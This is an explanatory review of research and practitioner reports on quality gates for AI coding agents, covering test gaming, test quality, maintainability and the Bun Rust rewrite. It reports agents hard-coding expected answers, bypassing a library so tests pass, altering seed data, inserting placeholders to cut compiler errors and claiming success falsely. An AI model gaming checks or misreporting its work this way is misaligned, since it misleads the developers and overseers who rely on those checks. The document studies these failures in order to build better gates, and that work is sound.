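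In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) put short programming problems in an environment where an agent could write the expected answers into its code or edit the test files. They checked for this with held-out tests, a language model as judge and a check for edited test files. Both Codex and Claude Code cheated openly in some runs. The judge detected cheating better than the held-out tests did, perhaps because code can fail a held-out test through an honest mistake as well as through memorised answers.

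### One agent generalised and another memorised

*EvilGenie* deliberately let agents game its tests. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) did so by accident in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, which used a task from their own product. Their app helps people memorise the Quran, and it must work out from a noisy speech transcript which verses someone recited and where each verse begins and ends. Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each had three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments. The agents kept a change only if it lowered an error score on 258 recordings. An empty program scores 2.0.

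All six runs arrived at the same general algorithm. Claude Code then stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, with an average error of 0.078. Codex went on for 16 to 30 experiments and reached 0.007, partly by writing answers for individual recordings into the program. Its final programs contained 19 to 41 verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. The scoring script printed the correct verses in its failure reports, which made them easy to memorise, and the instructions didn't forbid doing so.

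In a second round, the researchers held back 107 of the recordings, stopped printing the correct answers, told both agents about the held-out set and isolated the runs from each other. The memorised verse numbers disappeared. On the held-out recordings, Codex's error in finding and splitting verses averaged 0.085, against 0.121 for Claude Code. Codex did worse on the full score, but only because one run classified a non-recitation as a recitation. The held-out set had only two non-recitations, so that error made the score half a point worse.

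Codex was already slightly ahead of Claude Code when Claude Code stopped, so a poor general algorithm doesn't explain why Codex memorised. It did so later, when few honest improvements were left, and Claude Code had called its own remaining errors unwinnable. An agent can therefore solve the problems it is able to and game the tests for the others.

Askarbekuly and colleagues label the two kinds of result "generalizer" and "metric-maximizer", and warn against reading the labels as fixed traits of the products. That warning is sensible, because each agent had only three runs on one task and Claude Code did cheat in *EvilGenie*. They also changed four things between the rounds, so nobody can say which of them stopped the memorising. The score had no pass mark. A gate that accepted any error below 0.1 would have passed all six first-round programs and given Codex no reason to continue.

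### Passing the tests without the product

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) reports a Microsoft experiment in which agents scored nearly full marks without delivering what the user had asked for. No agent could read the tests, although the blog post *The Check Becomes the Spec* describes the experiment as varying whether agents could see them. Some agents could run the tests, but they learned only each test's name and whether it passed.

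Ma and colleagues asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild an interactive data table as a library that other programmers could use in their own applications. The agent did the task 18 times, nine times each with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Ma and colleagues had 222 tests that operated the table in a browser. Because a library does nothing by itself, the tests ran against a demo page that was supposed to use it.

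In the six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. The agents had access in the other twelve runs and used it in eleven, passing 221 or 222 tests. But in seven of those eleven, the demo page had its own copy of at least one major function, such as sorting or selecting rows, and the library's version was unused or missing. One GPT-5.5 run passed 221 tests with a single 1,758-line file and no library.

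To confirm that a library was unused, the researchers replaced some of its code with code that does nothing. When they disabled column resizing in one GPT-5.5 library, all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they made the same change to a Claude library that the demo page did use, 12 of the tests failed.

This is probably displacement, since the agents raised the score by moving the work out of the product. Inability is a poor explanation for Claude, because all three of its runs passed every test with a working library when the instructions called the tests a development aid and not the goal. When the researchers removed that warning and some other guidance, two of three Claude runs bypassed the library in places. GPT-5.5 bypassed it with or without the warning, and none of its runs that used the library throughout passed more than 173 tests, so it may not have been able to pass every test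 that way. Still, in one run GPT-5.5 wrote that it planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe."

Ma and colleagues also argue that agents lack "validation self-awareness", the habit of trying out a product as its users would without being told to. The agents without the browser tests wrote small tests of their own code, but none tried the table in a browser. One considered it and decided the small tests were enough. The habit was missing from 18 runs of one agent product on one task, but it may not be missing everywhere, and the researchers leave open how common the problem is.

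Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, saw similar overconfidence when agents ran tasks in business software. One agent, told to order only from American vendors, searched company names for words like "American" and ignored the country field. The software reported coding errors but not policy violations, and agents almost always claimed success. Ivanov and colleagues think this can be viewed as specification gaming, but it may equally be an ordinary mistake that the software didn't flag.

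### Tests that the agent writes itself

SpecBench's visible tests came from its designers. In the discount-code example, the agent wrote the tests itself, and the example gate's only check on their quality is the 80% coverage threshold.

In 2014, Inozemtseva and Holmes tested how well coverage predicts a test suite's ability to catch faults. They measured 31,000 test suites for five Java systems and planted faults to see how many each suite detected. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults detected was only low to moderate. Coverage looks more informative when size is ignored, because larger suites tend to cover more code and also catch more faults. According to *Silent Success* (2026), the researchers concluded that coverage should not be used as a quality target.

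Andrews, Briand and colleagues called coverage a sensible and practical measure after studying an industrial program, according to *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016). *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) reports that coverage is a useful guide to which language model's tests find more real bugs. Among suites from the same model, though, the correlation is typically below 0.2. For a team that uses one agent, a rise in coverage from 80% to 90% is therefore very weak evidence that its tests will find more bugs.

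The checks a test makes seem to matter more than the code it runs. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a study by Zhang and Mesbah in which the number of assertions (comparisons with an expected result) correlated strongly with how many faults a test suite caught. But an assertion helps only if its expected result is right, and an agent may take that result from the code it is testing.

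Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They planted faults in 145 merged pull requests from the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed and that a model-written test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version without seeing the correct one, and the researchers ran that test on both versions.

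Suppose a 10% discount wrongly takes 10 euros off every order. An order of 50 euros then costs 40 instead of 45, while an order of 100 costs 90 either way. The four possible outcomes, with the range across the three projects, are:

| Outcome | Example | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|
| passes only on the faulty code | expects 40 for an order of 50 | 8.4% to 16.9% |
| passes only on the correct code | expects 45 for an order of 50 | 2.4% to 4.8% |
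| passes on both | expects 90 for an order of 100 | 41.4% to 69.5% |
| fails on both | expects 30 for an order of 50 | 15.9% to 37.0% |

A test that expects 40 is worse than no test, because it will fail when somebody fixes the discount. These percentages apply to code that already has a fault, so they don't mean that one in ten of all generated tests is harmful.

Most tools make the problem worse by keeping a generated test only if it passes on the current code, because a test that exposes a fault fails on that code. Charoosaei and colleagues could count the fault-exposing tests only because they kept tests that still failed after six rounds of revision, which ordinary tools would discard. Among tests that passed on the faulty code, between 11% and 29% required the faulty behavior. A gate that requires all tests to pass applies the same rule. An agent whose new test fails can pass the gate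 either by fixing the code or by changing the test's expected result.

When the researchers carried each fault and its harmful test forward through later versions of the project, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced the fault at the end. Most of the others dropped out because someone had rewritten the faulty code. This shows that ordinary changes to a project seldom expose a test with the wrong expectation. It doesn't show how long a real bug would survive, because the researchers reinserted the fault each time. The faults were also artificial, and the model was small and had only code to work from, so an agent that also has a clear specification might do better.

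In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 command-line programs and had them write test suites without seeing any code. The researchers ran each suite on an average of 74 versions of the program, each of which broke one requirement. Separately, the same agents built the programs from the same specifications, and the researchers scored these programs with held-out tests.

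| Model | Broken versions detected | Agent's tests that were valid | Held-out tests its own program passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The best agents wrote tests that were nearly all correct but missed about half of the broken versions. Their own programs worked well, so misunderstanding the specification can't explain much of this. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a working copy of the program raised its detection rate only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

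The suites often lacked combinations of inputs, which SpecBench's visible tests also leave out. For example, one program had to search every file the user listed. GPT-5.6 Sol's suite missed a broken version that ignored the second file, because its tests never listed more than one. Some of the shortfall was due to reasoning effort, since the same model's detection rate rose from 31.3% at its lowest reasoning setting to 46.5% at its highest.

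The researchers designed the broken versions to be hard to notice, and 73% of them fail only one test in the full reference suite. Real bugs often break several things at once, so a detection rate of 55.5% doesn't mean that 44.5% of real bugs would go undetected.

A test that finds a fault helps only if the agent acts on the result. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 requests that coding agents had failed to fulfil. In at least 43 of them, a test that later failed in grading was also failing the last time the agent's own test runs reported it.

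## Studies of the quality of code that passed its tests

Held-out tests can show that a program behaves incorrectly, but not that it is badly written. A change can meet the specification and still duplicate existing logic or make the next change harder. Some researchers have shown such changes to the maintainers who would have to work with them. Others have had agents build on the code, or tracked whole repositories for months.

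### Patches that maintainers would turn down

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An issue counts as solved when a patch passes the project's tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers review 296 patches for 95 of these issues. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. The patches came from five models, and most had passed the tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a model or a person had written each patch.

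The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally merged. They approved only 68% of these, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is unacceptable. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers would merge for 34% of the issues gets an adjusted score of 50%. On this scale, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. Even after adjusting, METR concludes that maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

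Some of these rejections weren't about how the code was written. Maintainers gave a main reason for each one. They could cite code quality (verbose code, or code that ignores the project's standards), but they could also say that the patch broke other code or didn't solve the issue. Better tests might have caught those last two, which are faults in behaviour.

The mix of reasons for rejection differed by model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers approved hardly any more of its patches, because they rejected many of the additional passing patches for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. Test performance and code quality can therefore improve at different times.

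Some features of the study favoured the models. The maintainers saw no linter or test results, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests. Others worked against the models. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since their own projects had merged them.

The gap ranges from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest and Sphinx had one reviewer each, so we can't tell how much of the variation comes from one person's strictness. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out about a year ago. METR found weak signs that the gap was widening over time, but they mostly disappear when the analysis includes only the models that led the field at their release. The study is good evidence that passing tests overstated the quality of code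 from 2024 and 2025, but we can infer little from it about the size of the gap today.

### Agents building on agent code

Researchers can judge whether code is easy to change by asking a maintainer or by changing it themselves. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an agent make the changes. They took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, each a bug fix, new feature or refactoring in a real project. For each task, they deleted the bodies of the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the rewritten code only if it passed all the tests that the original had passed and didn't already happen to solve the task. The agent then attempted the task twice, once starting from the human code and once from its own.

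A gate that requires all tests to pass would treat the two starting points as equal. The table shows how much the share of solved tasks changed, in percentage points, when agents built on agent code instead of human code.

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
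| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agent code was the worse starting point in 12 of the 16 comparisons, but some of these comparisons rest on very few tasks. The FeatBench row covers only 16 tasks, so one task is worth about 6 points, and every difference in the Multilingual row appears to amount to a single task. SWE-bench Pro has many more tasks and larger changes, and three of the four models did clearly worse there when they started from agent code.

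Patel and colleagues ran each combination only once, so chance must explain some of the differences. But chance should favour each side about equally, and in the 454 cases where only one of the two starting points led to success, it was the human code 64% of the time. The average drop was largest for refactoring, at 8.2 points, compared with 4.1 for bug fixes.

The obvious explanation would be that agents write more complicated functions. The data don't support it. Neither cyclomatic nor cognitive complexity in the rewritten code predicted which starting point would win. The clearest predictor in the code itself was a change in how a function handles bad input or errors. For example, the human version of a function might contain the first of these lines and the agent's version the second:

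```python
rate = config.tax_rate
rate = getattr(config, "tax_rate", None)
```

If someone forgets to set the tax rate, the human version stops with an error. The agent's version continues with an empty value, and the program fails somewhere else or prints a wrong invoice. Both pass every test that sets a tax rate. They also have the same coverage, complexity and duplication, so the example gate scores them equally.

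A change of this kind multiplied the odds that only the human code led to success by 1.83 (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). But when a language model examined the failures one by one, it traced only about a fifth to such a change, and Patel and colleagues don't know what caused most of the rest.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to the agents. OpenAI warns that tests from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one specific change. Here, the tests for the second task came from people working on the human version. If a test requires a particular type of error that no specification mentions, agent code can fail it without being any harder to extend. Such a failure may still reflect a real problem, because other parts of a real program may rely on the same error.

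The agents' task was easy in another respect, because they filled in functions whose names and arguments a person had already chosen, inside a project that people had designed. If the agents had made those decisions themselves, the next change to the code might have been even harder.

### Programs that agents extend themselves

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) leaves the design to the agent. Chapados and colleagues tested their complexity and coverage lists on this benchmark. The current version has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. The first version had fewer problems, so figures in older articles may not match the ones here.

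One problem is to build a command-line tool that searches source code. In the first stage, the tool searches only Python files for fixed text and regular expressions. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches based on the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that hard-codes Python in its first version has to undo that work in the second stage and again in the fifth. The agent starts each stage in a new session with only the existing code and the next specification. Agents never see the tests or the quality scores, and the standard prompt simply tells them to solve the specification.

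The benchmark measures verbosity as well as erosion, which it defines as the metrics-in-the-loop study does. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as rebuilding a list without changing it. If a 1,000-line program has 300 duplicate lines and 200 lines that match a pattern, and 60 lines are in both groups, its verbosity is (300 + 200 − 60)/1,000, or 0.44, which is also the average for agents' code.

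Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. A growing program naturally gains some complex functions, but the average complexity of the most complex function in each program also rose, from 27.5 to 69.0.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth stage, the function had grown to 240 lines and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which handled seven options in seven nearly identical pairs of branches. This kind of repetition accounts for most of the rise in verbosity. Duplication grew by 96%, while the density of lines matching the wasteful patterns hardly changed.

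Orlanski and colleagues ran the same measurements on 473 open-source Python repositories:

| | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Mean verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Mean erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

These comparisons are imperfect because the agents wrote new command-line tools and small services, while the human repositories include web frameworks and scientific libraries. A small tool may have more of its logic in one place. But human hobby projects with under 100 GitHub stars had about the same erosion as major ones, so comparison with famous software isn't the only reason the agents' code looks bad.

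The paper also reports that erosion grew five times faster in agents' code than in the human repositories. That figure is less meaningful because it compares the change per stage, in which the agent adds a whole feature, with the change between consecutive sampled commits in the human repositories.

Most of the code in these averages did not pass its tests. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at only 14.8% of stages, and no model solved a whole problem. The standard is severe because each stage's tests include all the earlier ones, so an early mistake can keep counting against the agent. Even when Orlanski and colleagues left out the earlier tests, GPT-5.5 passed only 28.1% of stages. The results therefore describe how agents' code develops in general, and code that passes a gate could be better or worse.

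Orlanski and colleagues also tried asking for better code, with a prompt that lists habits to avoid:

| Model | Erosion without and with the prompt | Verbosity without and with the prompt | Stages that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

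The prompt made the code much better from the start, but the code usually still got worse from stage to stage. Only GPT-5.4 ended with better code than it began with. Another prompt, which required a written plan before any code, improved quality less. On average, the two prompts raised the cost of a stage by 12%.

The number of stages GPT-5.5 got right fell from 29 without the prompt to 18 with it. But the figures without the prompt come from each model's best run. If the prompted runs weren't chosen the same way, part of the drop comes from picking a lucky run. GPT-5.3 Codex had no drop.

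### Repositories before and after they adopt agents

Benchmarks leave out most of what happens in a real project, including any reviewing and tidying people do after an agent's change. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) followed 518 open-source repositories that began accepting pull requests from agents, mostly in the spring and summer of 2025. They matched these with similar repositories that had not adopted agents and compared how the two groups changed over time. If complexity rose by 50% in a repository that adopted agents and by 10% in its matches, the estimated effect would be 1.5/1.1 − 1, or about 36%.

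Some of the repositories had no sign of an AI code editor, while others had used one before their first agent pull request. The study analyses them separately:

| Change after adopting agents | No AI editor (401 repositories) | AI editor first (117 repositories) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Share of duplicated lines | +8% (not significant) | −1% (not significant) |
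| Lines added per month | +77% | −6% (not significant) |

Larger programs have more complexity and more warnings, so the study adjusts for the number of lines. The repositories that already used an AI editor help check that adjustment, because their complexity rose even though they didn't start adding code any faster. However, their complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, which agents can't have caused unless people were using them without leaving a trace. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences concerning, but too isolated to show a clear trend before adoption.

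This study found no clear rise in duplication, whereas in SlopCodeBench copying drove most of the increase in verbosity. The two studies measure duplication differently, and in a real project people may notice copied code and remove it. An agent working in an existing project also has functions to reuse, which it lacks when it starts from an empty directory.

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined whether written instructions for agents made a difference in the same repositories. These instructions are files in the repository that tell every agent its conventions, such as running the linter before finishing. Among repositories that had no AI editor before their agents, complexity rose by 53% in those without such files and by 27% in those with them. Warnings rose by 24% and 14%, respectively.

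These numbers are a reason to write the instructions, since that takes little effort, but they are weak evidence that the instructions work. Projects with instructions were also more popular and more active, and may have been more careful in other ways. The researchers recorded which repositories had the files at the end of the study, so some teams may have added them after seeing what agents did to their code.

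The difference may even be due to chance. On the study's logarithmic scale, the two increases in complexity are 0.423 and 0.236, with standard errors of 0.118 and 0.077. The difference is 0.187, with a standard error of about 0.14 if we treat the estimates as independent. That assumption is only roughly right because they share a control group.

The duplication results are also odd. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues find that duplication rose by about 15% in repositories without instructions and 14% in those with them, but the original study found an increase of 8% for all these repositories together. An overall figure should normally fall between the figures for its parts, so I would put little weight on any of the duplication estimates.

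### Security behind passing tests

Functional tests use the inputs that a program's designer expected, so they can miss faults that an attacker triggers with other inputs. A download page can pass all its tests with names like `invoice.pdf` and still return the server's list of user accounts to anyone who asks for `../../etc/passwd`. The adoption studies count all static-analysis warnings together, so they don't show whether faults like this became more common.

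Denisov-Blanch and colleagues mention controlled studies that found no significant increase in vulnerabilities from AI-assisted code. Those studies concern assistants whose suggestions a person can reject, so the findings may not apply to an agent working alone. Kadam's linter loop is closer to a quality gate, and it seems to have reduced security warnings much more than it improved security. A clean report from a security linter is therefore weak evidence that code is safe, even when the code passes all its functional tests.

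### Neglect or lack of skill

Like the gaps in SpecBench, these results could mean either that agents neglect quality that isn't checked or that they can't produce it. Telling the two apart requires a study that varies what the agent is checked on. Neither METR nor Patel and colleagues did this, and the adoption studies don't record which repositories used gates or what those gates measured. None of these studies can therefore show that a gate made code worse than it would have been without one. In SlopCodeBench, most programs deteriorated without a gate.

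There is good evidence that the agents can already write simpler functions, because they do so when asked. GPT-5.5 more than halved its erosion when a prompt told it what to avoid. Chapados and colleagues' complexity list brought erosion close to zero on nearly the same problems, although with different models. METR also expects better prompting to fix many of the code-quality problems its maintainers found.

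That reasoning doesn't carry over to every quality. The prompts in SlopCodeBench mostly failed to stop the decline from stage to stage, which could mean that agents are bad at designing for future changes, or that the task is hard for anyone, since nobody tells the agent what the next specification will contain. There is also no evidence on whether agents could have avoided the changes in error handling that Patel and colleagues found. Repeating their experiment with an instruction to keep the original error behaviour would test this. If the gap shrank, that would show the agents were already able to preserve that behaviour.

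### Whether messy code slows down later agents

Even a team that never reads its code would care if messy code made its agents fail or cost more to run. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, tested whether it does, using six pairs of repositories. The two versions in each pair behave the same and share an architecture, but one has far fewer SonarQube warnings. Agents created three of the pairs by merging functions, copying logic and adding dead code in clean codebases, and the other three by cleaning up messy ones. Both researchers work for SonarSource, the company that sells SonarQube.

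Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so cleanliness made little difference to success. On the cleaner code, it read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

The token savings are small compared with the noise. On six control tasks, set in parts of the code that were identical in both versions, the agent still read 3.8% more on the cleaner side. Of the other 27 tasks, 16 took fewer input tokens on the cleaner code and 11 took more, a split that chance alone would often produce. The drop in repeated visits is more convincing because it appeared in all six pairs.

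Token use also depended on how the cleaning changed the code. In one project, the cleaning replaced two functions of several hundred lines each with short ones that called about ten named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and it used 35% fewer input tokens on a task there. In another project, the cleaning added helpers around a long function but left that function in place, and the agent used 8% more. Splitting code to satisfy a complexity limit could either lower or raise token use.

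SlopCodeBench found almost no correlation between a program's erosion at one stage and the share of tests it passed at the next (−0.02), and only a weak one between erosion and the cost of the next stage (0.17). Program length predicted both better. Together with Patel and colleagues' results, this suggests that the structural metrics in a typical gate are weak predictors of whether an agent will succeed at its next task.

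Trivedi and Schmitt's results don't show that agents can work in any codebase, because they measured single tasks, not a year of changes built on one another. They also kept the architecture the same and varied mainly what SonarQube measures, so their comparison can't show how much worse an agent performs with the kind of structure that made one change to the analytics dashboard touch more than 40 files.

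## Reports from teams that run agents behind gates

The following eight first-hand accounts from people who run agents behind gates describe the gate itself, which the adoption studies do not. They are good evidence of how a gate can fail, but not of how often gates fail.

The authors chose what to report, and people tend to write when something has gone unusually well or badly. None of the reports has a comparison group doing the same work without the gate. Some authors also have something to sell or defend. OpenAI sells the agent its team used, Anthropic owns the project its model rewrote, and one developer assesses a gate he built.

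### Protected tests with unprotected data

Wahl (2026), in *Why AI Coding Agents Still Need Human Experts*, describes a system that handles money and whose code was mostly written by an agent. Its main check was a suite of end-to-end browser tests. Wahl's prompt forbade the agent to change those tests without a written plan he had approved, and the agent never changed them. Someone clicking through the application found wrong amounts even though every test was passing.

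Wahl asked the agent to go through its history. The agent had changed the seed data, the sample records that determine which cases the tests cover. For example, if a discount is wrong only for orders with two or more items, and every sample order has one item, the tests will pass despite the error. When Wahl restored the missing cases, the test suite failed. He fixed the bug and added the seed data to the list of what the agent may not change.

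This is tampering, because the sample records are effectively part of the tests. Wahl says the agent changed the data because he had blocked another way to make the suite pass. That is plausible, but he doesn't mention whether a test was failing at the time. If none was, the agent may have changed the data for an unrelated reason and removed the important cases by accident.

The bug shows that a rule protecting the test files left out something else that determines what the tests check. Wahl lists many other things that could do the same, including simulated services, environment variables and feature flags. In his post, which is on a software firm's website, he also uses the incident to argue that such firms will always need human experts, but one bug can't establish that.

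### A hundred thousand lines in a week

Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, studied a much cruder gate, a minimum line count. In a university course, 18 pairs of students had one week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines of code with coding agents. The median project had 11,115 lines. Three teams reached the target, and all three had added generated code that their applications never use.

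| Project | Lines counted | Lines without the filler |
|---|---|---|
| DeliveryFast | 137,733 | 742 |
| Trim | 201,848 | 6,711 |
| UmbraTrail | 196,302 | 128,452 |

For DeliveryFast, a student asked the agent how to get to 100,000 lines. The agent suggested generating them automatically and wrote a script that produced thousands of unused functions. UmbraTrail's agent warned that numbered filler files would artificially inflate the line count, but the team added them a day later anyway. The paper's summary says that all three teams met the target through unused code, but UmbraTrail would have met it without that code.

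Trim's filler was 13,000 tests that check facts such as whether 179 is at most 1,000. They would all satisfy a gate that only requires tests to pass. A coverage threshold would expose them, because they don't run any of the application's code.

Besides the padding, which gamed the metric itself, UmbraTrail's team tampered with the record of the team's work process. The course required a dated specification for each part of the system before its code was written. The team rewrote the repository's history to insert specifications, three of them dated before the repository existed.

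The students had read a median of 30% of the agents' code before committing it. Pinto and colleagues noticed the padding while counting lines, because some files repeated the same few lines thousands of times. They then audited all 18 repositories and learned from GitHub's activity log that the history had been rewritten. They now suggest that teachers set targets for working features instead of lines of code.

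The students had a grade at stake and decided to cheat, so the case is weak evidence of what an agent does on its own. It does show how little effort this kind of gaming takes with an agent.

### Bun's million new lines

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript applications. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude agents translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, and merged the result in May 2026 after 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates the cost at about $165,000 and says three engineers would have needed a year.

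The final gate was Bun's existing test suite, which could run against either version because the tests are in a third language, TypeScript. The whole suite had to pass on six platforms, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. At least two other Claude agents reviewed each change, with instructions to find faults. They saw the new code but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. Sumner read much of the code, but not all of it.

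The agents first gamed a gate at an earlier stage, when they only had to make the code compile. Some replaced functions that wouldn't compile with placeholders, which reduced the number of errors without translating anything. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he reports that both habits stopped within hours. The test suite would probably have exposed many of the placeholders later, since a function that does nothing tends to fail its tests.

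The suite did miss other faults. Users have since found 19 regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, and the team has fixed them all. One came from a line like this:

```rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert(file) == expected);
```

The line adds a file to a list and checks the result. The equivalent Zig code always ran, but Rust leaves out the whole line, including the insertion, when it builds the version that users install, so some web pages stopped updating properly while programmers edited them. In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.

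These are gaps in the tests. Neither mistake improved a score, so they aren't displacement.

The tests also couldn't show whether the rewrite had achieved its main purpose of preventing memory errors. Rust's compiler rules out most such errors, except in code marked `unsafe`. A week after the merge, Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code. It also found functions labelled safe that could still cause undefined behaviour, which means Rust doesn't guarantee what the program will do.

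A GitHub issue had already reported one such function, according to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). The team then began running Miri, a tool that detects undefined behaviour, on selected parts of the code, and fixed another serious fault in the same change (*Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB*, 2026).

The unsafe blocks aren't good evidence that memory safety got worse. Zig has no such label, so there is nothing to compare the count with. Sumner had also asked for a close translation and planned to clean it up later, but in July the count was still about 13,000.

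Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, doubts that the gate was strong enough. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) points out that the same tests had missed many bugs in the Zig version, and asks why anyone should trust them with a million lines of unreviewed code. He is right that the tests can't catch an old bug that the agents copied, and one of the 19 regressions involved an indexing mistake carried over from Zig. But the tests are better suited to checking that the new version behaves like the old one. "Unreviewed" is also too strong, given the reviewing agents and Sumner's own reading. Kelley is hardly neutral, since his post also describes how his relationship with Sumner broke down.

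Good evidence suggests that the port succeeded in important ways. In one of Sumner's tests, Bun packaged the same project 2,000 times, and memory use at the end was 609 MB, down from 6,745 MB before the port. Some of that drop may come from better leak detection that the team added alongside the rewrite. The best outside evidence comes from Prisma, a company that runs customers' applications on Bun. It had seen memory leaks and database connections that didn't recover after a pause, and both problems were gone in the Rust version.

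The team required more than a passing gate before release. Sumner merged the code in May but wasn't yet confident enough to ship it as a stable version, which came out on 20 August (Bun, 2026). In the meantime, the team commissioned repeated AI security reviews and began feeding random input to Bun's parsers around the clock, which led to about 15 further fixes.

### Two cases of displacement

In *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, Doernenburg (2026) describes using agents to add GitLab support to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows the status of software builds. The compiler was the main automatic check, and he read the code himself.

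Some requests to GitLab need an access token and others don't. The agent wrote functions that always required one, so a later piece of code that might not have a token wouldn't compile. Doernenburg pasted the error message back to the agent, which changed the call to this:

```swift
GitLabAPI.requestForGroupProjects(group: name, token: apiToken ?? "")
```

If there is no token, the program now passes an empty string. That compiles and more or less works, but programmers have to know that an empty string means "no token", and every similar call needs the same patch. The proper fix was to add a question mark to the function's definition, which in Swift marks the token as optional.

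This is displacement on a small scale, because the agent removed a measured fault, the compiler error, with a change that made the code harder to understand. Other problems in CCMenu were cases of neglect. The agent rebuilt web addresses in several places instead of using existing functions, and the copies often lacked an option that the tests relied on. It also proposed a cache that the application didn't need. Doernenburg noticed these problems and steered the agent away from them.

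He calls the exercise an anecdote. He used Claude Sonnet 3.5 for his first attempt and Sonnet 4.5 for his second, which he found noticeably better. Both models are now old, so the specific mistakes matter less than how the agent responded to the error message.

The other clear case of displacement is the lengthening chain of small components in the analytics dashboard, which the developer noticed in the code.

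*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* also describes the developer's attempt to measure coupling directly. A custom tool counted the imports and calls between files, and a Claude model turned the numbers into a report. In it, the model criticised two heavily used files that the developer had deliberately designed that way. Another AI review, with detailed prompts about modular design and access to the code itself, was much more useful. It found, for example, login-related code in a component that was only supposed to connect modules. A file with many connections can be well or badly designed, so a simple limit on coupling would probably have blocked some sound code.

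Rules about which parts of the program could import which others worked better. The agent broke them a handful of times and then corrected itself. But the rules covered only known folders, and the agent sometimes created new folders they didn't cover. The developer fixed this by requiring every new file to be in an approved folder.

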